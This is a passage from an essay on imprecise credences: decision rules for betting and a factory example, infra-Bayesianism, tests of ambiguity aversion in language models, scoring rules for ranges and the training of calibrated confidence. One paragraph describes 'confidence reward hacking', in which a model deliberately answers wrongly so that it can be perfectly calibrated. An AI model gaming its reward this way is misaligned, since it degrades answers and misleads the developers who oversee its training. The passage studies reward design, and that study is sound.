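This argument does not refute the worst-case rule, as Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. He had considered each bet by itself, but someone who knows that bet B is coming can work out what they will do about it before they answer on bet A. Seidenfeld had raised this point by email, and Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich had made it independently.

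Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, lays out the calculation for the range of 10% to 80%.

| | Lowest expected gain if you accept B | Lowest expected gain if you refuse B |
|---|---|---|
| You have accepted A | $5 | −$5 |
| You have refused A | −$7.50 | $0 |

If you follow the worst-case rule, you will accept B after accepting A and refuse B after refusing A. You are therefore choosing between a certain $5 and nothing when you decide on A, so you accept it. The comparison with Sally does not undermine this reasoning, because B is a gamble by itself but removes all the risk when you already hold A.

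According to Chandler, this defence assumes that you know your own credal set, expect to choose rationally at the second bet, are certain that your opinion will not change, and remember what you did about A. He proved that under these conditions the worst-case rule never leads you to refuse both bets, whatever the range.

E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance can still lead you to refuse both A and B. Suppose you expect to accept B half the time, whatever you do about A. If your set of probabilities for the claim includes 80%, then at that probability the expected value of accepting A is $0 and that of refusing it is $5. E-admissibility therefore permits you to refuse A. It then permits you to refuse B if the set also includes 10%, because refusing B is better at that probability.

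Chandler also denies that refusing both bets breaks the rule against choosing an option that is worse in every case, because you never choose directly between taking both and taking neither. You decide about A first and about B later. If this is right, the intuition that refusing both is irrational needs a separate defence, and Elga admits to having no further argument for it.

### Can you predict your own choices?

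Mahtani agrees with Elga that refusing both bets is irrational, but she thinks looking ahead is not an adequate reply, because people with inexact credences cannot predict their own bets. If someone asks whether a jar holds at least 150 sweets and you have only glimpsed it, you may give an answer, but a passing feeling could easily have changed it. She expects the same to be true of anyone offered a bet whose price falls inside their range.

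The instability can also appear over time. In another of her examples, you accept two bets, but five minutes later the bookmaker says the slips have blown away and offers the same bets again, and you refuse them. If your choices are this unstable, you cannot know at bet A what you will do at bet B. She therefore asks for a rule that allows unstable choices but excludes refusing both bets. Plans and sequences could do this, but the objection about Sally would still need an answer.

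This is a good objection to the worst-case rule as a description of people. It is weaker against a program that calculates lower and upper expected values and follows the rule every time, because the program's developers can predict its choice exactly. A language model that samples its answers is more like the person with the jar of sweets, and it could fail to predict its own second choice even if instructed to use the worst-case rule.

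Others question whether a rule must forbid refusing both bets. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with inexact credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions without them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that permit refusing both bets but don't recommend it. They add that reasoning like Elga's would also show that any two goods can be ranked. Someone torn between two careers could likewise make a series of permissible choices and end up worse off than a more decisive person.

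Sarah Moss makes a similar comparison with moral dilemmas. A person in a dilemma may act on one of two conflicting values without giving up the other. On her account, a person with a credal set can similarly act by identifying with one exact credence in it. This helps to explain why refusing both bets looks wrong to some people and acceptable to others. If you identified with 80% when you refused A, you have every reason to accept B, and you would have to change your mind to refuse it. Whether it is a fault to change your mind without new evidence is much the same question as whether your plans should bind you.

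Readers discussed planning ahead again in a 2026 forum debate about Elga's paper. A commenter named Evan treated the problem as a single choice among A, B, both and neither, and ruled out "neither" because "both" always beats it. Evan admitted that this is close to judging the sequence as a whole.

Another commenter, Michael, argued for accepting A without relying on a plan. Accepting A rules out ending up with neither bet, while refusing it leaves some chance of that unless you can guarantee that you will accept B. So in some cases accepting A is certain to turn out better, and in the rest there is no decisive reason either way. Michael would set those aside and accept A.

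A third participant posted objections that the language model Claude had written on Elga's behalf. The most useful was that accepting A is certain to do better only if you would accept B after accepting A and refuse B after refusing A. The worst-case rule produces that pattern, but E-admissibility does not guarantee it. Michael called the objections bad arguments and defended reasoning backwards from the last choice as the normal way to handle any series of decisions.

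Michael's argument is reasonable, but it adds a rule about avoiding sure losses to permissive rules such as E-admissibility. At the 80% probability in the earlier calculation, refusing A has an expected gain of $5, and Michael's method disregards this gain because the outcome is uncertain. The argument shows that inexact credences need not lead someone to refuse both bets, but it doesn't show that credences alone determine what to do.

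### Refusing free information

Elga's remaining objection is that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. The statistician I. J. Good showed that, roughly speaking, free information has positive value for someone with exact credences. They expect to choose at least as well after learning something, because they can always ignore it. Dilation, in which learning something widens a range of probabilities, undermines this result for credal sets.

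Suppose the factory has to deal with one of the older components, and learning which of the two production lines made it would widen the estimate of its chance of failure from exactly 20% to a range of 0% to 40%. Looking up the line is free, and the inspector costs 12.

| | Keep | Replace | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst expected loss without knowing the line | 20 | 16 | 15.2 |
| Worst expected loss after learning the line | 40 | 16 | 18.4 |

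If the factory doesn't check the line, it inspects the component at an expected loss of 15.2. If it does check, the worst-case rule leads it to replace the component at a loss of 16, whichever line it finds. A factory that foresees this should pay up to 0.8 to avoid learning the line.

The harm comes from how the factory expects to respond to the information. No distribution in the credal set makes the information harmful in itself. For example, if line A's failure rate is 0% and line B's is 40%, the factory does best to keep components from A and replace those from B, for an average loss of 8. Minimax regret avoids the problem in this example because it favours inspection both before and after the factory learns which line a component came from.

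It would also help if the factory could commit in advance to inspecting the component regardless of what it learned, because looking up the line would then leave it no worse off. But after learning that the component came from line A, it would have to go through with an inspection whose worst expected loss is 18.4, when it could replace the component for 16. Under the planning rule, Sally similarly had to stick to an earlier plan when she no longer had a reason of her own to do so.

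A decision rule that gives an AI system a reason to avoid evidence, even occasionally, has a serious defect. A system that followed such a rule correctly might skip a free test and look careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele have shown that part of Good's result still holds for credal sets, so the problem need not arise with every free test.

### Infra-Bayesianism

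Some AI alignment researchers use the worst-case rule for a different reason. In the usual theory of learning, a system starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which gives exact probabilities for everything it might observe. The theory's guarantees typically depend on one of these hypotheses being true. But the real world includes people, other machines and the system itself, so a complete description of it may be far too complicated to be on the list.

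Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis need not describe the world completely. For each policy (a plan for what to do after any history of actions and observations), a hypothesis gives a credal set of probability distributions over what could happen. The agent finds the highest expected loss across each policy's set and chooses the policy for which it is lowest.

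In the factory, a partial hypothesis might be that each new component has a 10% to 30% chance of failing, whatever happened to the others. The true chance might vary with the weather, the supplier and the age of the machines, but the partial hypothesis can be true even if the agent has no hypothesis about any of those. Kosoy calls such a hypothesis a coarsening of the truth. If the hypothesis is true, replacing every component costs 16 each, and inspecting every component has an expected cost of at most 16.8 each, however the causes interact.

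An agent can also assign exact probabilities to several partial hypotheses and learn which ones hold. Researchers measure its success by its regret, defined here as how much its worst expected loss under a hypothesis exceeds that of the best policy for that hypothesis. Under certain conditions, an agent that gives every hypothesis some initial probability and then plans optimally will learn to do nearly as well as if it had known the right one from the start.

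One reader of an introduction to the theory found it strange to average over hypotheses while assuming the worst within each. Kosoy replied that the averaging is optional, since researchers can assume the worst across hypotheses too. Averaging is useful because complex hypotheses take longer to learn, so it makes sense to give less weight to mistakes about them.

Choosing whole policies in advance also resolves the two earlier puzzles. Accepting both of Elga's bets guarantees $5, and no other policy guarantees more. In the production-line example, the policy "look up the line and inspect anyway" has a worst-case expected loss of 15.2, so the agent has no reason to pay to stay ignorant.

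Someone who judges each choice separately will still ask why an agent should follow its policy once it has learned the line. That question matters less to a developer, who chooses one program for all the cases it will meet and can judge it by its overall results. Elga's argument is about what a perfectly rational agent may do at each moment, and a program can be worth installing even if it would fail that test.

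The guarantee holds only if the credal set contains the true process. If the set is very wide, the agent may replace every component forever. The theory also describes idealised agents, and its theorems do not show that any trained language model reasons this way.

### Ambiguity aversion in language models

People often choose as if they were following something like the worst-case rule. With Ellsberg's urn of 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion, most people prefer betting on red to betting on yellow, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or blue". No exact probability for yellow fits both preferences, because the first requires yellow to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. Chandler points out that the worst-case rule produces both preferences. The lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0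 for yellow, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or blue".

Preferring known chances to unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested language models for it in *Sparks of Rationality* (January 2026). They had versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 choose between two urns, with the same prize, such as $30, for drawing a red ball from either. One urn held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the other held 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most models chose the known urn nearly every time, far more consistently than people typically do.

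One version of Olmo 3 mostly chose between the urns based on the order in which the options appeared, so its apparent indifference was not really a response to the question. Randomizing the order revealed this.

The preference is striking because other results from the same tests were close to what an ideal calculator would produce. With step-by-step reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model took gambles with known odds almost exactly when their average payoff was higher than a guaranteed sum. It also showed little sign of weighing losses more heavily than gains.

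The experiment does not show that these models hold credal sets. A model that, by symmetry, had an exact credence of 50% for the unknown urn would be indifferent between the urns, so it could choose the known urn every time without lowering its expected winnings. The prompt required a choice and had no option for a tie. Tak and colleagues varied the size of the prize but kept it equal for the two urns. Raising only the unknown urn's prize to $31, as in the small-improvement test, would break a tie. If the models still chose the known urn, that would be much better evidence of ambiguity aversion.

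Models may also have learned the human preference from accounts of Ellsberg's experiment, or their answers may reflect the possibility that whoever filled the unknown urn left out the red balls. Yang and colleagues found that the worst-case rule often matched two models' answers, which is suggestive but has similar problems. The models in the urn experiment are also much less capable than today's best, so the results may not apply to current systems.

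Tak and colleagues could also change this preference. Adding signals associated with sadness to the models' internal activity made two of them less averse to the unknown urn. In a separate test with known odds, telling Qwen3 to act as if it were afraid made it refuse nearly every gamble. If a system advises a factory to replace an uncertain component, the factory needs to know whether that advice reflects the evidence, a deliberate rule or the wording of the prompt.

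### Paralysis and who should choose the rule

Jon Williamson objects that ranges leave people unable to decide. Someone whose range for a coin landing heads runs from 0 to 1 has no way to rank a bet on heads against the same bet on tails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that being unable to rank some options is part of what ranges are meant to represent. It adds that even if ranges make decisions difficult, this would not show that they describe belief inaccurately.

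That is a fair defence of ranges as an account of belief, but the factory still has to act. If the system stalls, the component stays in service without being replaced or inspected, which has the same effect as choosing to keep it, the option with the highest worst-case loss of the three. Chow's rule also failed to settle the choice when the penalty for abstaining fell inside the range. In both situations, developers who adopt a permissive rule also need to specify what the system does when the rule permits several options.

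The eight trials cannot show whether the worst-case rule or minimax regret is better. The choice depends partly on how much the decision maker is willing to give up for protection against an unfavourable probability. A factory with spare cash might accept the risk of an expected loss of 16.8 for the chance of one as low as 13.6, while a factory close to bankruptcy might not. That is a reason to leave the choice to the user, who bears the losses and usually knows more about them than the system does.

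However, the user should not always have the final say. If a failed component could injure passengers, the factory bears only part of the loss, and a regulator may reasonably require a more cautious rule. A system that handles thousands of components an hour cannot ask about each one, so somebody must choose its rule beforehand. Letting the system choose its own rule is the least attractive option, because the models' choices in these tests shifted so easily.

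A system that only gives advice may not need to choose a rule. It can report the range and explain that keeping the component is cheapest if the probability is below about 14%, inspecting it is cheapest from 14% to 25%, and replacing it is cheapest above 25%. The factory's staff can then see how their decision depends on the probability and judge how much they trust the ends of the range.

The factory can also see that a lower inspection price or more testing could settle the choice. If the inspector charged no more than 8.4, inspection would be at least as good as keeping or replacing across the whole range. The same would be true at the current price if the factory tested ten more components and two failed, because Walley's model with *s* = 2 would then give a range of 15% to 25%.

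## Rewarding honest reports of uncertainty

A factory that uses "10% to 30%" to choose between keeping, replacing and inspecting a component needs that range to reflect the system's actual uncertainty. For exact probabilities, Brier's score encourages honesty because forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report their own credence. Finding a score that does the same for ranges is much harder.

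### Ways to grade "10% to 30%"

Brier's score is calculated from a single probability, so anyone grading a range has to choose a number from it. The table gives the penalties for the new component under several choices.

| Report and method of grading | Component fails | Component survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 to 0.3, by its worst member | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 to 0.3, by the average of its two ends | 0.65 | 0.05 |
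| 0.1 to 0.3, by its best member | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| 0 to 1, by its best member | 0 | 0 |

If the factory grades a range by the number in it that scores worst, an engineer who believes 10% to 30% gets a better score by reporting 20%, whatever happens to the component. Averaging the scores of the two ends also favors reporting 20%, though only by 0.01. Grading by the number that scores best encourages engineers to report wider ranges than they believe, since 0% to 100% always gets a perfect score.

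The natural fix is to score a range by the probability in it that does best, then add a penalty for the range's width. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, tried adding the full width. A forecast of 25% to 75% then gets a total penalty of 9/16 whether or not the event happens, while a forecast of exactly 50% gets 1/4, so forecasters still score better by giving a falsely precise number.

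A smaller penalty for width does not help either, because no single rate encourages honesty both from an engineer with a precise credence and from one with a range. If the factory adds a penalty of *k* times the width, the range from 0.1 to 0.3 adds 0.2*k*. An engineer whose credence is exactly 0.2 expects a total penalty of 0.16 for reporting 0.2 and 0.106 + 0.2*k* for reporting the range, so *k* must be at least 0.27 to keep this engineer honest. Another engineer has the credal set from 0.1 to 0.3. Calculated with the credence of 0.1 from that set, the expected penalty is 0.1 for reporting 0.2 and 0.058 + 0.2*k* for reporting the range, so honesty is no worse than reporting 0.2 only if *k* is at most 0.21.

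### Why no single score works

The same conflict arises for every scoring rule. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) call a rule for ranges proper if the honest report's expected score is at least as good as any other report's under every probability distribution in the forecaster's credal set. The rule is strictly proper if the honest report's expected score is also better under at least one of those distributions. They prove that a rule can be proper only if it gives every report the same score, so no rule is strictly proper.

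The proof compares two forecasters. The first has the vacuous range, "0 to 1". That range includes 0.2, so if the probability is 0.2, the expected score for reporting "0 to 1" must be at least as good as for reporting "0.2". The second has an exact credence of 0.2 and must expect "0.2" to score at least as well as "0 to 1". Both conditions can hold only if the two reports have the same expected score at 0.2. The argument works for every other probability too, so anyone with an exact credence could report "0 to 1" and expect the same score, which means the scoring rule gives them no reason to report their credence honestly.

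Seidenfeld and colleagues had already shown that no continuous rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for ranges. A graph helps to explain why. Each report is a point, with its penalty if the component fails on one axis and its penalty if the component survives on the other. The exact reports form a curve from one corner to the other. A range graded by its worst member lies above that curve, so some exact report beats it whatever happens. A range graded by its best member lies below the curve and beats some exact reports whatever happens. For instance, "0.1 to 0.3" graded this way beats an exact 0.25, which has penalties of 0.56 and 0.06, so someone who believes 0.25 has a reason to report the range. The only other possibility is a range that lies on the curve, which ties with some exact report.

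### Can the pursuit of accuracy require a range?

If scores measure how close a belief is to the truth, the theorem also bears on what people should believe. Joyce holds both that beliefs are rational because of their accuracy and that unspecific evidence requires a range of probabilities. In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly more general version of the theorem to argue that these views cannot both be right.

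Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a short argument to the same effect. She assumes that a numerical measure of accuracy changes smoothly as an exact credence changes. She also assumes that if a state of belief is coherent, whether exact or not, no other state is at least as accurate in every outcome and more accurate in some. As an exact credence in heads rises from 0 to 1, its accuracy if the coin lands heads rises from the minimum to the maximum, so at some point it equals the accuracy any given range would have if the coin lands heads. The two must then be equally accurate if the coin lands tails, because the second assumption rules out a difference in only one outcome. So for every range, some exact credence is just as accurate however the coin lands, and someone who cares only about accuracy cannot be required to prefer the range.

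A defender of ranges might object to measuring the accuracy of an inexact belief with an exact number. Schoenfield therefore gives a second proof, in which accuracy can be any kind of object. It covers a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 5% and 95%. The range from 0.05 to 0.95 and an exact credence of 0.5 are both symmetric between heads and tails, so each is as accurate when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails. If the range were more accurate than the exact credence in one case, it would be more accurate in both, which she has ruled out.

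Other philosophers have looked for ways around these results. Critics point out that the proofs compare beliefs about a single claim and its negation, and argue that someone with exact credences can do worse once claims about long-run frequencies are included. This is fair, but a second-order probability also deals with frequencies. According to *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, some measures of accuracy support ranges, but only when combined with certain decision rules. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield use an approach based on educated guesses to argue that moving from an exact credence to a range without new evidence is always irrational, but moving from a range to an exact credence can be rational. This would permit a language model to settle on a number because its output format requires one.

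None of this refutes Kaplan, who argues that credence gaps do justice to the evidence. Schoenfield herself concludes that if some evidence does make ranges rational, an interest in accuracy cannot explain why.

### Grading the two ends separately

The theorem of Singh and colleagues assumes that a forecaster prefers one report to another only when it has a better expected score under every probability distribution in the credal set. A forecaster who follows the worst-case rule can compare any two reports, and Seidenfeld and colleagues found a way to get such a forecaster to report honestly.

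They grade each end of the range with its own version of Brier's score. A lower end of *x* gets a penalty of (1 − *x*)² if the event happens and 1 + *x*² if it doesn't. The extra 1 makes the penalty larger when the event doesn't happen, so the lowest probability in the credal set always gives the highest expected penalty. A forecaster who wants to minimize the worst-case expected penalty therefore reports that lowest probability. For the upper end, the extra 1 applies when the event does happen.

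If the two penalties are added together, a single number again scores better than an honest range. An honest report of 0.1 to 0.3 gets a total penalty of 2.30 if the component fails and 1.10 if it survives, while a report of exactly 0.2 gets 2.28 and 1.08. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore keep the penalties separate. They compare reports on the lower end first and use the upper end only to break ties, so the forecaster can't give up accuracy at one end for a gain at the other.

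This method doesn't produce a single number, which training by reward normally uses. A developer could ask for the two ends of the range in separate conversations and reward each answer by its own rule. But each rule is also an ordinary proper score for exact credences, so a model that had learned to maximise its average reward would give the same exact probability for both ends.

### Drawing the method at random

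A decision maker who receives a range of probabilities needs a way to act on it, such as taking the midpoint or assuming the worst. In a scheme by Singh and colleagues, the decision maker tells the forecaster beforehand which method they will use, and pays the forecaster a share of whatever the decision earns.

A fixed method isn't enough. If the factory announces that it will always use the midpoint, reports of 10% to 30%, 0% to 40% and exactly 20% all lead to the same decision and the same payment. Singh and colleagues instead have the factory choose its method at random after it receives the report. It might draw a weight between 0 and 1, then move that fraction of the way up the reported range to get the probability it uses. The forecaster knows how the factory will draw the weight but not which weight it will draw.

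Suppose the factory applies the Brier score to the probability it ends up using, and every weight is equally likely. The table shows how three reports score for an engineer whose own probability range is 10% to 30%.

| Report | Penalty the engineer expects | Average penalty if the component fails | Average penalty if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.157 | 0.643 | 0.043 |
| 0.2 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.040 |
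| 0 to 1 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The engineer expects the honest range to do best. In a simulation with a belief of 40% to 60%, Singh and colleagues likewise found that only the true range had the highest expected score. But when the weight was fixed at one half, reporting exactly 50% scored as well as the true range.

The scheme works only if the factory has a different best action for every probability and every weight has some chance of being drawn. The factory fails the first condition because it has only three options. It would inspect the component at any probability from about 14% to 25%, so its decisions could not reveal where in that interval an estimate lay.

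The most important condition is that the engineer applies each weight the factory might draw to his or her own beliefs when calculating the expected penalty. If the factory draws the upper end, the engineer calculates as though the chance of failure were 30%, and if it draws the lower end, as though it were 10%. An engineer who used 20% throughout would do better to report 20% than the range. Over many draws, reporting 20% also gets an actual penalty about 0.003 lower on average than the honest range does, whether the component fails or survives.

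That small difference matters for AI because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some outputs more than others, pushes the model towards outputs that have received more reward on average. It does not use how the model would have judged the reward under its own credal set. Under this scheme, training would therefore slowly shrink an honest range to its midpoint. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for later work. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) proposes a procedure for finding out how much imprecision a user wants in a classifier's predictions.

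### Training models to state their confidence

Developers have much better tools for rewarding honesty when a model reports a single probability. If they reward only correct answers, the model gains by guessing, and its stated confidence doesn't affect the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the model gives an answer and a confidence, and the reward combines correctness with a proper scoring rule.

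The two parts have to be balanced. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes "confidence reward hacking", in which a model deliberately answers wrongly because it can then be perfectly calibrated. Suppose a model's best answer has a 30% chance of being right. The model can give that answer and report 30%, or give an answer it knows is wrong and report 0%.

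| Reward | Best answer, 30% confidence | Deliberately wrong answer, 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer | 0.30 | 0 |
| Minus the Brier penalty | −0.21 | 0 |
| 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 for a correct answer, minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0 |

When correctness and the Brier penalty have equal weight, a model with probability *p* of being right expects a reward of *p*² for an honest report. This reward is never negative and rises with *p*, so the model gains both from trying its best and from honestly reporting its chance of being right. Tan and colleagues prove that the incentive to try holds at every level of confidence only if the Brier penalty has no more weight than correctness. Damani and colleagues, who proposed the equal-weight version, found no clear evidence of such hacking in realistic training, but Tan and colleagues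 found it on practical datasets when the rewards were badly designed.

The reward with equal weights is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Reporting 70% confidence is equivalent to answering on every exam with a confidence target below 70% and abstaining on the rest. Averaging the exam scores over all targets, with more weight on the lower ones, gives exactly the same reward.

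*RL-ARC* (October 2026) extends this kind of training to the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as in its final answer. All these methods reward an exact probability that an answer is right. Developers who want calibrated numbers can therefore choose among methods backed by proofs, but there is no comparable method for training models to give honest ranges.

Second-order probabilities have the same problem. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) argue that no loss function seems to reward a faithful second-order report the way proper scoring rules reward a faithful probability. This result goes further than their earlier criticism of evidential networks.

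### What exact numbers preserve

Evidence also suggests that exact numbers contain information that vaguer forecasts lose. Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts of world events from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. When they rounded the forecasts to match common verbal categories, including those recommended to intelligence analysts, the forecasts consistently became less accurate. The loss did not depend on extreme probabilities or short time horizons.

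If a forecaster's numbers are right and evenly spread, rounding them to the nearest 10 percentage points adds less than 0.001 to the average Brier penalty. Sorting them into five equal categories adds about 0.003, and sorting them into three adds about 0.009. The first digit of a percentage therefore matters far more than the second, and whether the second is worth reporting depends on the forecaster's skill and the stakes.

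AI systems now have that kind of skill on some questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In spring 2025, the gap was 20 points.

These results are evidence against the idea that a single number for a one-off event is always arbitrary. They don't show that every number is well founded, since tournament questions tend to be ones that somebody can settle within a reasonable time. Rounding also isn't a fair test of ranges, because a reader can work out the midpoint of a range like 17% to 23% but can't get one from the word "unlikely".

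### A number and how far it would move

A forecaster can also give an exact number and its resilience, meaning how far new evidence would move it. Using Laplace's rule, the engineer would say "20%, and one more failure would raise it to 27%" for the new type, and "20%, and one more failure would make almost no difference" for the older type. A customer can then tell the two apart without the engineer having to defend the ends of a range.

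Another advantage of resilience is that ordinary scoring rules can reward people for reporting it honestly. Seidenfeld and colleagues describe called-off forecasts, which count only if some condition is met. The factory could ask for the probability that a second component will fail if the first one does, and apply Brier's score only when the first one fails. An engineer who believes this probability is 27% but reports 20%, to make the estimate look firmer than it is, expects an extra penalty of about 0.005 each time the forecast counts. The result of Bengs and colleagues doesn't apply here, because the factory asks about two components instead of one.

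The possible new estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must also average out to the current one. If a failure would raise the estimate from 20% to 27%, a survival must lower it to about 18%. Someone who expects their estimate to rise on average should already have raised it.

Ranges can be rewarded in a similar way if they concern a quantity that somebody will eventually measure. Gneiting and Raftery give a proper score for such intervals. For a 90% interval, the penalty is its width plus 20 times the distance by which it misses the measured value. The factory could therefore ask for a range for the failure rate among the next 1,000 components. The impossibility theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns reported sets of probabilities, not intervals for a measured quantity.

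People sometimes use ranges to express resilience without saying so. "30% to 50%" can mean that the speaker has an exact credence of about 40% and expects to end up somewhere in that range after another day's work, or that the speaker has no exact credence. A listener can't tell which unless the speaker explains. A speaker who does have an exact credence could convey more by stating it, along with the amount of work the range assumes.

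Resilience is relative to particular evidence. One more trial might move the engineer's estimate by seven points, while the manufacturer's own records might move it by fifty. A system that reports resilience therefore needs to name the evidence. It also needs an exact credence, so reporting resilience doesn't help a believer with a real credence gap.

### Separate scales for likelihood and confidence

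The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses two scales to express uncertainty. Its likelihood scale assigns fixed probability ranges to terms such as "likely" (66% to 100%) and "unlikely" (0% to 33%). Its confidence scale runs from very low to very high, and depends on how good the evidence is and how much the experts and studies agree.

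On these scales, failure within a year is "unlikely" for both of the factory's component types, but confidence is low for the new type and high for the older one. The confidence scale also handles conflicting evidence better than Walley's model, which did not show that the two laboratories had opposite results. On the IPCC's scales, survival would be "about as likely as not", with low confidence because the laboratories disagree.

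The main weakness is that no outcome can show that "medium confidence" was wrong. A partial check would be to test whether low-confidence estimates later change more than high-confidence ones, which would make the scale a coarse measure of resilience. The word "confidence" can also be confusing when applied to AI systems, because researchers already use it for the probability that a model's answer is right.

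| Form of report | New type (1 failure in 8) | Older type (200 in 1,000) | Can a scoring rule reward honesty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| Range | 10% to 30% | About 20% | Not with a single score |
| Number with resilience | 20%, or 27% after one more failure | 20%, or 20% after one more failure | Yes, with called-off forecasts |
| Two scales | Unlikely, low confidence | Unlikely, high confidence | Only for the likelihood |
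| Words alone | Unlikely | Unlikely | Only if each word has a fixed meaning |

### What models mean by "likely"

In most conversations, AI systems express uncertainty in words rather than ranges or percentages. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability they attach to each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly always put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" at 0%, 50% and 100%.

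In between, the models' numbers were higher. The biggest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because people tend to split between taking the word to mean almost no chance and taking it to mean nearly even odds. The average values of "likely" and "unlikely", which should add up to 100% because the words are opposites, add up to only 85% for people and about 96% for models.

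Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a word that fits it, and separately asked what number the word stands for. Most models gave a number close to the original, but a few did no better than chance. Asking for an explanation made each model's answers more consistent but increased the differences between models. A user who switches between models may therefore see the same word used with different meanings.

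A model may understand what a word means and still not use it that way. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, took the words models use to express confidence in their own answers and worked out which probability for each word best predicts whether the answer is right. For GPT-4o on a set of science questions, "very likely" corresponded to 0.36, while people take it to mean about 0.85. "Almost certain" corresponded to 0.68, compared with 0.92 for people.

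These figures are rough. Three phrases came out at exactly 0.355, and "likely" came out at zero, which probably reflects a handful of answers. GPT-4o is also an old model. Still, the study measures how often the model is right when it uses a word, which matters more to users than how the model defines the word. Duan and colleagues found that values learned from one model's answers worked fairly well, but not perfectly, for others, so a developer would need to check each new model.

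### How readers respond

An honest report can still mislead if readers misunderstand it. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested the IPCC's probability terms on members of the public in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range next to each term brought their interpretations closer to the official ones and helped them tell the terms apart.

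Developers may worry that users will trust a system less if it reports uncertainty. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues showed readers figures on subjects such as unemployment, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One experiment ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The ranges were for measured quantities, though, and readers may find a range of probabilities harder to interpret.

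With AI systems, too much trust is often the bigger problem. Petridis and colleagues cite experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers and became more confident when the explanations were longer, even though longer explanations were no more accurate. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave people medical questions and answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less often and got more of the questions right, apparently because they followed fewer of its wrong answers. A loss of trust can therefore be a benefit if it is concentrated on unreliable answers.

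None of these experiments directly compares three ways of reporting the same AI forecast: a range, a number with its resilience, and a two-scale report. Such a comparison would be cheap to run and could measure whether readers make better decisions, which matters more than whether they like the format.

### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models lists calibration as part of honesty. Claude should admit when it is uncertain or doesn't know, and should not convey a belief with more or less confidence than it has. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, ranks a confident right answer best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It also tells models to express uncertainty in ordinary language by default, and to give percentages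 only when a user asks for them.

Both standards suit a system with exact credences. OpenAI ranks the possible results in the same order as a proper scoring rule would, if "no answer" counts as a report of even odds. OpenAI's preference for ordinary language is harder to defend, because GPT-4o's words for confidence matched its accuracy only loosely, and a percentage next to the word would take very little extra effort to read.

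Neither standard settles what a system should do if its evidence supports no single number. A system with a credence gap would violate Anthropic's standard by reporting only "20%" for the new component, because that conveys a more definite belief than the system has. But a developer who rewards the system with any of the scores now in use will train it to report only the single number.

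## What overseers can check

Current training methods favour a single number even when there is little evidence, so an overseer (a person or body responsible for checking an AI system's beliefs and conduct) cannot trust a report of "20%" or "10% to 30%" without checking it. The overseer can compare reports with one another and with later events, the system's choices, and activity inside the model. But a report can accurately reflect a belief only if the system has one, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs.

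### Do language models have credences?

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to a model usually mean it literally, because they want models to be honest about their internal states. Keeling and Street think it plausible that models have credences but consider the evidence inconclusive. A model's statement that it is 75% sure is weak evidence, because training teaches models to imitate people who talk that way. Credences might explain abilities such as moving through a simulated space by text commands and then describing its layout, but statistical patterns in language might explain them too.

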